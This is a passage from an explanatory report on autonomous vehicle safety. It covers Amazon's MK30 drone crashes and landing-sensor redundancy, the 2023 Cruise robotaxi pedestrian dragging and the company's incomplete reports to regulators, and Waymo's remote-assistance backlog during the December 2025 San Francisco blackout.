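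Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, where people and pets might be close by. The MK30 does not need to land there, which may be why Amazon removed the switches. But the MK30 still has to land at its base, so its software needs a reliable way to detect the ground.

Amazon also said, in a statement carried by Drone News Africa, that its tests are meant to push aircraft "past their limits". A closed range is the right place to discover a bad update, but a simulated delivery in light rain or no rain should be within a delivery drone's limits.

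The company kept delivering to customers until 17 January 2025, when it paused the service. It said its main concern was dust at its site near Phoenix, Arizona, which in extremely rare cases could distort the altitude readings, and that the Oregon crashes were not the primary reason. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March, and deliveries resumed in April. Kudrna said the drones now used multiple sensor inputs, so a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. She declined to explain how the system works.

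### Two confirmations and a shared cause

As with the furnace thermometers in the refinery example, a second landing sensor helps only if it rarely fails together with the first. The probability that sensors A and B both falsely report a landing is

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong)

Assume that each sensor gives a false landing signal on 1 flight in 1,000. These numbers are invented.

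| What must report a landing | Chance that B is wrong when A is | False landings per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | – | 1,000 |
| A and an independent B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| A and B, if both err only in rain | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| A and B, if the same rain always fools both | Certain | 1,000 |

In the third row, it rains on one flight in ten and the sensors make errors only in rain, so each sensor's error rate on those flights is 1 in 100. If A gives a false reading, it must be raining, so B is ten times as likely as usual to make an error. In the last row, the second sensor adds weight and cost but no protection.

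A squat switch backs up a lidar better than a second lidar would, because raindrops can confuse a beam of light but do not push in the switch's metal prong. The pair could still fail if one program reads both sensors, since a bad update could corrupt both signals or change the rule that compares them. Dust could also affect any sensor that relies on light, so two such sensors tested only in Oregon might appear independent there but fail together in the Arizona desert.

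Requiring both sensors to agree makes the software miss more real landings. If each sensor misses one landing in 1,000, the software will miss about two in 1,000. After a missed landing, the drone would sit on its pad with its propellers running, which is dangerous for anyone who approaches but much better than a fall from 66 metres. The MK27's two-of-three rule, like the one in the furnace's safety system, reduced missed landings as well.

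### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on customer flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the NTSB's records, has a detailed account of the first collision and a separate record for the second drone with the rest of the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at a building site 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) from Amazon's base |
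| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area's rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the base |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 46 metres west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58:08 | Its data stop about 49 metres east of the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned the rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up soon after the 06:58 morning scan, so the ground crew could not have seen a raised boom then, and it had been standing for nearly two hours or longer when the first drone hit it. But the crane was already on site during the scan, and a crew that also asked about parked cranes might have learned that it would be raised.

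The drones' planned route was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the tip of the boom was at 197 feet and that the drones hit the boom at 150 to 165 feet. The first drone recorded a height of about 200 feet just before the collision, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. The planned route left almost no margin above the boom, and this type of crane can reach 300 feet.

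The MK30 can detect some obstacles. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test at Pendleton in which an employee deliberately flew another drone above an MK30 that was hovering over a delivery point. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but struck a cart that the test team had placed below. After coming to rest on the ground, the MK30 made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

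The Tolleson flight data show no sign that the first drone detected the crane. It was still at its planned height when its data stopped, about 1.4 seconds from the crane at top speed. A crane's lattice boom is mostly empty space, which may make it hard to detect. The second drone's recorded height fell from 200 to 60 feet in the last four seconds of its data. It was flying east and its data ended east of the crane, so the drop was probably a fall after the collision rather than an attempt to avoid it.

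Police initially believed the drones had been flying "back to back", according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). The flight records put the collisions nine minutes apart. The second drone stayed at the base for more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. The crane operator had stopped work and was assessing the damage when the second drone arrived.

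Seven minutes is enough time to stop a drone from taking off, even though it is too short to investigate a crash. Software could do this automatically by blocking departures along any route where a drone has disappeared. If the missing drone had only lost its radio signal, a few orders would arrive late. The NTSB's account does not include when Amazon's staff noticed the loss or why the second flight went ahead.

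Amazon, rather than a regulator, paused its Arizona drone deliveries. The company planned to resume them on Friday, two days after the collisions, following an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The federal investigations had barely begun (Bloomberg, 2025, *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes*).

Amazon's review found no fault in its systems, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. The drones may well have worked as designed, but the procedure was weak because it kept a route open for about five hours between scans and allowed another drone to depart after one had been lost without explanation. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots,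 argued that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to "a systemic problem".

### More collisions near homes

Seven weeks later, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. It made a safe contingency landing with damaged propellers. Amazon reported the incident and paid to repair the cable. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* reports that the FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB did not open one, because the incident was too minor to meet its threshold.

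A similar accident a year later was more serious. Jackson and Cooper (2026), in *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*, report that on 20 November 2026 a drone delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, then crashed into a garage. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, the drone hit a cable while climbing away, lost a propeller and became tangled in power lines. The electricity company had to cut power to a nearby home to remove it. Amazon said nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating.

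Amazon tests whether a drone can return safely after losing a propeller by using software to stop one motor in flight. A cable strike is a harder case because it may also damage other parts or throw the drone off balance. The Waco strike gave warning of this hazard without causing serious damage. An investigator that waits for serious damage may miss such warnings, so Amazon has to act on them itself.

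On 4 February 2026, between the cable strikes, another MK30 hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Fox Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building* quotes a witness who saw sparks and said the propellers were still moving after the drone fell. Amazon apologised and said it was investigating the cause.

We would need a count of the service's flights to judge from these incidents how dangerous it is. FLYING reported in November 2025 that Amazon had given no update on its number of deliveries since passing 100 in 2023. Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At that volume, one cable strike per million deliveries would mean 500 strikes a year.

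### Rules for flights beyond sight

The FAA's basic rules for commercial drones, known as Part 107, date from 2016 and cover aircraft of up to 55 pounds. A pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The MK30 can exceed the weight limit. In Tolleson, Amazon was flying it as a cargo operation under a different set of rules, Part 135, with an FAA exemption.

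The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case permission for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight with standard requirements. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) says these include operator certification, remote identification and the ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the review is continuing and that the FAA must by law issue the rule by 7 December. A transport department official said at an industry event that the final rule would be close to the public proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

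Part 108 would also shift responsibility. AirData, which sells drone software, says Part 107 is written for individual remote pilots and Part 108 for organisations. The shift makes sense for drones that fly themselves. In the February 2025 test crash, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, yet it classified one of its formal findings under the pilot's control of the aircraft. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. In Tolleson, the important decisions were how often to scan the route and when to stop launching, which an organisation can control much better than a person watching a screen.

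Much of the debate has been about collisions with crewed aircraft. The proposal would give drones right of way over some aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Private pilots object, and AVweb notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. These concerns are serious, but Amazon's reported accidents on customer flights involved obstacles that cannot broadcast their position or give way to a drone, namely a crane, two cables and a building.

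## The Cruise crash of October 2023

Designers usually plan for a self-driving car to pull over when something goes wrong, because it can stop far more easily than a delivery drone. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

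Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. Neither firm assessed Cruise's wider safety practices, and the public version of Exponent's report has many redactions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two timelines and is more critical of the company.

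### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where the woman began to cross against the signal.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan |
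| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| +5.8 | Its software detects a fault in the wheels' motion |
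| +8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi's software had tracked the pedestrian for about half a minute before the crash. While she was in its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. Koopman argues that this broke a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path.

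Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed. It braked about half a second too late. Human drivers typically need more than a second to react, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

Exponent also doubted that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian by reacting when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. At that moment the robotaxi was 2.9 seconds from the point of impact, or about 23 metres at its speed. It later stopped from a slightly higher speed in roughly 8 metres. The robotaxi therefore had room to stop, but its software did not treat a collision in the next lane as a reason to slow down.

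### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity from factors including the type of object and which side of the car it hit, then chose a response. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The software had stopped correctly identifying the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, but this did not change the response.

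The software worked out the position of the impact from its record of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was so close to the car that the lidar sensors could barely detect her, with only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in their view. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which led it to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

Even with the impact position misidentified, the robotaxi should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. If the software had correctly identified the impact position, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

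The software never recognised that a woman was under the car. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel slip, so the wheels' rotation no longer matched. The car had reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) by the time the software treated this mismatch as a fault in the car and ended the manoeuvre, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. It also acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

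### What would have kept it still

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, away from traffic. The robotaxi was arguably already in that condition when it first stopped, for a twentieth of a second. Moving out of the lane reduced the risk of another collision only if nobody was under or beside the car, and the software had not confirmed that.

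Some of the missing information was available. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs without identifying or tracking them. It had also tracked a pedestrian a few metres away until moments before the impact. Better perception software could have combined these clues. Even without it, a simpler rule would have worked, requiring the car to stay put after hitting anything that might be a person until a human had looked. Cruise's software already classed the object as a possible person, so it could have followed this rule.

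*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation and keeping a safety driver in the car among the measures that could have prevented the dragging. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, so a single car waiting for them would have blocked its lane for little longer than they took to assess the scene. Lanes could be blocked for longer if many cars needed an answer at once. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly, though he has no direct evidence of this.

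The assistants had little chance of stopping the pull-over. They connected partway through, apparently with slightly delayed video, and the car stopped by itself a few seconds later. Cruise told the California DMV that the car had moved on its own and that the assistants gave it no input until after the final stop. The assistants could have protected the woman only if the car had waited for their response before moving.

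### What Cruise's staff knew

The assistants, contractors in Arizona, were the first people at Cruise to see what had happened. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one saw the woman thrown onto the front of the car and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm either account, because one assistant declined an interview and the other did not respond. Koopman infers that the remote team knew of the dragging almost immediately. The notes show that they noticed the movement, but not whether they realised the woman was under the car.

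A bystander called 911. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to tell the assistants to keep the car still.

Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor at 9:49 p.m., 20 minutes after it happened, and did not raise it to the highest level until 11:31 p.m. Before then, a contractor at the scene found blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. The contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos, but Cruise had the phone brought in instead of having the images posted to the usual chat channel. The contractor believed this was to protect the woman's privacy.

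The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. By then Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had found in data from the remote assistance centre that the car had driven forward after stopping. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 employees. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, he replied that he believed so. The evidence had existed since the first few seconds but took more than six hours to reach the people handling the crisis.

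Managers discussed the dragging in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. They were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the crash without mentioning the Nissan, and they decided not to amend Cruise's public statement. Into the afternoon, press staff kept telling reporters that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Press staff had believed the claim when they drafted it overnight, but the senior ones now knew it was false.

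Engineers and safety staff also asked whether to ground the fleet until Cruise had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise described it as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The circumstances were rare, but any Cruise car that hit a person lying on the road could have made the same error. The driverless fleet kept running in California for another three weeks.

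### What regulators were shown and told

Cruise planned to play the full video in its meetings on 3 October and wait for questions. Its main federal regulator was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety.

| Who Cruise briefed | What they saw that day | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's transport adviser | Full video, with connection problems | No |
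| NHTSA | Interrupted video in the meeting, full video at 1:40 p.m. | No |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| Public Utilities Commission | No video | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times | Yes, after officials asked |

Wood was presenting from home, and his internet connection kept failing. Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Wood had prepared an explanation but did not give it, because nobody asked.

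The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought Wood had probably played, or tried to play, the whole video, but a forensic check of his computer was inconclusive. The DMV did not receive a copy until 13 October. The Utilities Commission received one on 19 October, and its analyst disputes Cruise's claim to have offered to show the video on 3 October.

The written reports are easier to judge because they do not depend on anyone's memory or internet connection. NHTSA required a report within one day, with updates after 10 and 30 days, covering events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's first report omitted the pull-over and the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it did not know about them, but the deputy general counsel who approved it did. In the second report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It added the pull-over and the dragging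 to the third report in early November, after GM urged it to.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm hired by Cruise and GM, found no proof that staff intended to mislead regulators, though it did not interview any regulators. In Cruise's favour, the company sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same day. But witnesses recalled a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Luu's notes on the legal review quote an internal message from that day calling it a "bigger concern" that no regulator had realised the car moved. Even by the firm's account, Cruise's staff knew that regulators might have missed the dragging, the most important fact, and did not correct them.

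### Suspension, recall and fines

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, citing the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose the pull-over. Within days, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere.

On 2 November, a month after the crash, Cruise recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles. By then it had developed a software update that would have kept the robotaxi still on 2 October, but the consequences of its poor reporting lasted more than a year.

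Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million for the omissions and had offered $75,000. The Utilities Commission settled for $112,500 in June 2024.

On 30 September 2024, NHTSA announced that Cruise would pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete crash reports. On 14 November, in an agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. This admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's more charitable interpretation of events.

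All three penalties were for Cruise's reporting, rather than for how the car drove. They totalled about $2.1 million, probably much less than Cruise lost by taking its cars off the road. Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced the shutdown. That is plausible, but the DMV also considered the car's behaviour a reason for immediate suspension, so Cruise might have lost its permits even with full disclosure.

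GM announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, and the programme began closing that week, as Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* notes. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably only part of the reason.

### What regulators could have found without Cruise

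Investigators could probably have established on their own that the car had moved. Blood marked its path, and a video on social media showed where it finally stopped. The police also had a 14-second clip from the robotaxi showing the first collision. The morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone could work out how far the car had travelled by comparing its footage up to the impact with the social media video.

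The information reached regulators indirectly. City officials noticed the car's movement when they watched the full video, and the DMV learned of it from another government agency. The first public report, by Forbes on 6 October, relied on a San Francisco politician. NHTSA's investigation also covered three other incidents involving pedestrians, and two of the four cases had appeared only on social media.

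Only Cruise's data, not evidence from the street, could show why the car moved. The data recorded that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, that its map was mislabelled, and that no remote assistant had ordered the manoeuvre. A regulator needs to know the cause to judge whether the rest of the fleet could do the same thing.

Regulators could require companies to submit the complete video and sensor records with the first crash report, so that an omission in the written summary would matter much less. NHTSA's staff discovered the dragging by watching the video Cruise sent them, even though nobody at Cruise had pointed it out.

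### Federal crash reporting in 2026

The current rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. It covers automated driving systems and more advanced driver assistance. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the main conditions are that the system was engaged during the 30 seconds before the crash and that the crash led to a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or another specified outcome.

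Companies must report such a crash within five calendar days of learning of it, according to a May 2026 NHTSA notice. They report other crashes involving automated driving systems monthly. Under the version of the order in force in October 2023, Cruise had one day to report this crash. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a five-day deadline for less serious crashes under that version. A longer deadline gives companies time to check the facts, but Cruise's ten-day report was no more complete than its first.

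NHTSA calls these reports a primary source of information about possible defects, so it depends heavily on the companies it regulates for this information. It acknowledges on its public crash data page that companies have sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance in their reports. In December 2024, Engadget cited a Reuters report that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to repeal the order, but NHTSA kept it and shortened it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory reporting remains essential.

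The order governs what companies report after a crash, but not whether a car may move before someone has checked underneath it. In July 2026, NHTSA announced the first update of its guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, including post-crash procedures and remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

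## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark junctions to request confirmation from remote assistants, who could not keep up with the requests. Some of the stopped cars blocked buses, an ambulance and fire crews. The Cruise robotaxi, in the same city, had done its worst harm by moving when it should have stayed still.

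### From noon to the evening

A Waymo car is designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

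Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city responded in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) includes the mayor's text messages to Waymo, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained.

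| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first reports of dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and later gets stuck behind a stalled Waymo car |
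| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the places he listed are clear |

Waymo says its cars had few problems with unlit traffic signals for the first five hours. It says the requests surged because the outage lasted into the evening and covered so much of the city. The surge began at about sunset, so darkness may also have lowered the software's confidence, although Waymo has not said so.

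In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), outside experts at first guessed that the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo's figures make a general loss of contact unlikely, because nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves. But a longer power cut could also disable mobile masts, in which case extra assistants wouldn't help.

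### Stoppages are not vehicles

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. It also recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance.

Some accounts report the number of these stoppages as the number of cars that stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county transport authority, gives a similar figure. Both are wrong, because only 829 Waymo cars spent any time in the outage area. The stoppages average nearly two per car, so some cars must have stopped more than once. The Voice of San Francisco correctly distinguishes stoppages from cars.

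Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, Waymo's cars would have made more than four successful crossings per stoppage. The true ratio was higher, since the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other people's driving. But the ratio is a poor measure of the effect on the city, because a single stopped car can block a narrow street.

The length of the stoppages matters more, and Waymo has not published it. At two minutes each, 1,593 stoppages add up to at least 53 hours of stopped cars, and the real total could be several times higher.

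According to Waymo, more than 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car continuing on its own. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved two more cars, while SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals in all. City records list at least four incidents in which first responders moved stalled cars, and the city believes its staff under-reported such cases because they had more urgent work.

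At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to disclose the number of stoppages, claiming confidentiality. It released the total three weeks later. The city still lacks the durations and locations, which it wants for emergency planning. Confidentiality is harder to justify for these stops, which took place on public roads in front of witnesses, than for details of a company's software.

### Dispatchers on hold

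The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, a stalled Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late.

The fire department's records include three cases in which Waymo cars got in its way. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car so more crews could arrive. The ambulance that left at 5:14 p.m. reached its destination 40 minutes late. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come.

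The third case was a building fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:32 p.m., the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area, and it repeated the message five minutes later. A Waymo car still blocked one of the fire crews. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to that hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. The longest lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. They were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day, so waiting for Waymo took time from their other work.

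Waymo had some warning of this problem. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor sent a text. In December the mayor's phone was again the most reliable way to reach Waymo, which is a poor arrangement for a city that may face several emergencies at once.

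Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but it did not move cars already stuck, and Waymo let passengers finish their rides. A suspension therefore has to come well before the streets are blocked.

### How the queue grows

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The number on duty the night of the blackout may have been different. The other figures in this example are assumptions, because Waymo has not published them.

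Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The 70 assistants can then clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute and reaches 1,200 after 20 minutes. A car that sends a request at that point has to wait

1,200 / 140 = 8.6 minutes

which is nearly nine minutes for a decision that takes 30 seconds. If the number of new requests then fell to 80 a minute, the assistants would need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

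Staffing that looks generous on an ordinary day can fail in this way. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars normally asks for help once every 30 minutes, which makes 100 requests a minute. The causes are unrelated, such as a badly parked lorry in Phoenix and a closed lane in Los Angeles, so the total would usually stay between 80 and 120, and a capacity of 140 seems ample.

If a blackout in one city makes 800 of the cars each send a request every six minutes, those cars send 133 requests a minute. The other 2,200 still send 73, bringing the total to just over 200. Demand has doubled, even though every car is working as designed and about three-quarters of the fleet is unaffected. A margin above average demand protects a company against chance variation, which mostly cancels out across a large fleet, but offers little protection when a shared cause makes hundreds of cars send the same request at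 the same time.

The nine-minute figure is too high in one respect, because it assumes that cars go on sending new requests while they wait. If they do not, the wait levels off at *w* minutes, where

800 / (6 + *w*) + 2,200 / (30 + *w*) = 140

This gives a wait of about four and a half minutes. But an assistant may need longer to judge a dark, congested junction than a parked lorry. If each request from the blackout area takes a minute, the wait rises to about 12 minutes. A modest increase in the difficulty of each request can therefore lengthen the wait as much as a large increase in the number of cars.

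The order in which assistants answer also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may lengthen delays more than a staff shortage alone would. For example, if five cars are stuck in a line and an assistant answers the third one first, that car still cannot move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the road ahead is clear.

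Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to first responders who called the hotline. The hotline was supposed to be the backup when remote assistance had not moved a car, but both became overloaded at the same time.

### Senator Markey's questions to seven companies

To replace the assumptions in the queue example with real figures, outsiders would need to know how often the cars send requests for help. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies for that figure in February 2026. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that none of them would tell him.

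The companies gave various reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles use remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency varies and that the truck company is confident in its procedures. May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly, that companies do not measure it in a standard way, and that the number is confidential. According to Tech Daily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo also called the figure confidential but said that requests per mile had "materially reduced".

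Motional came closest to giving useful data. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. This suggests that its software has improved at driving around obstacles, but the percentages do not show whether the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

May Mobility is right that the rates are hard to compare. One company's cars may request help with every double-parked van, while another's may do so only when they are stuck. But a regulator needs to know whether each company has enough staff for its own worst hour, which doesn't require ranking them. To find out, it could require each company to report its peak number of requests and its longest waits.

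The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
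| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |

Markey's office worries that delays like these could leave an assistant with an outdated view of the road. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A quarter of a second matters little to a car stopped at a dark junction when its request waits several minutes in a queue. Latency matters much more if the car keeps moving while it waits for an answer.

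Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. About half work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences rather than American ones. Markey considers this a safety and security risk. Waymo replied that network quality matters more than distance, and a Waymo manager told San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, that the assistants' location had no bearing on the blackout. That is probably right, since the evidence points to too many requests rather than slow signals. The licences are a more reasonable concern, because an assistant who has never driven in the United States may know its traffic rules less well.

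All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer. Software can reject advice that conflicts with what it detects, but it asks for help when it is unsure what it has detected.

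Unlike the other companies, Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars, though it describes this as a last resort. According to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or slower, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, which is enough to hit someone stepping out in front of it. Tesla's latency is therefore the most important figure missing from the table.

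Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff and said he was preparing a bill to regulate it. His earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would require companies to report unplanned stoppages, according to his office. This requirement would be more useful to cities than a limit on latency.

### Who or what was at fault

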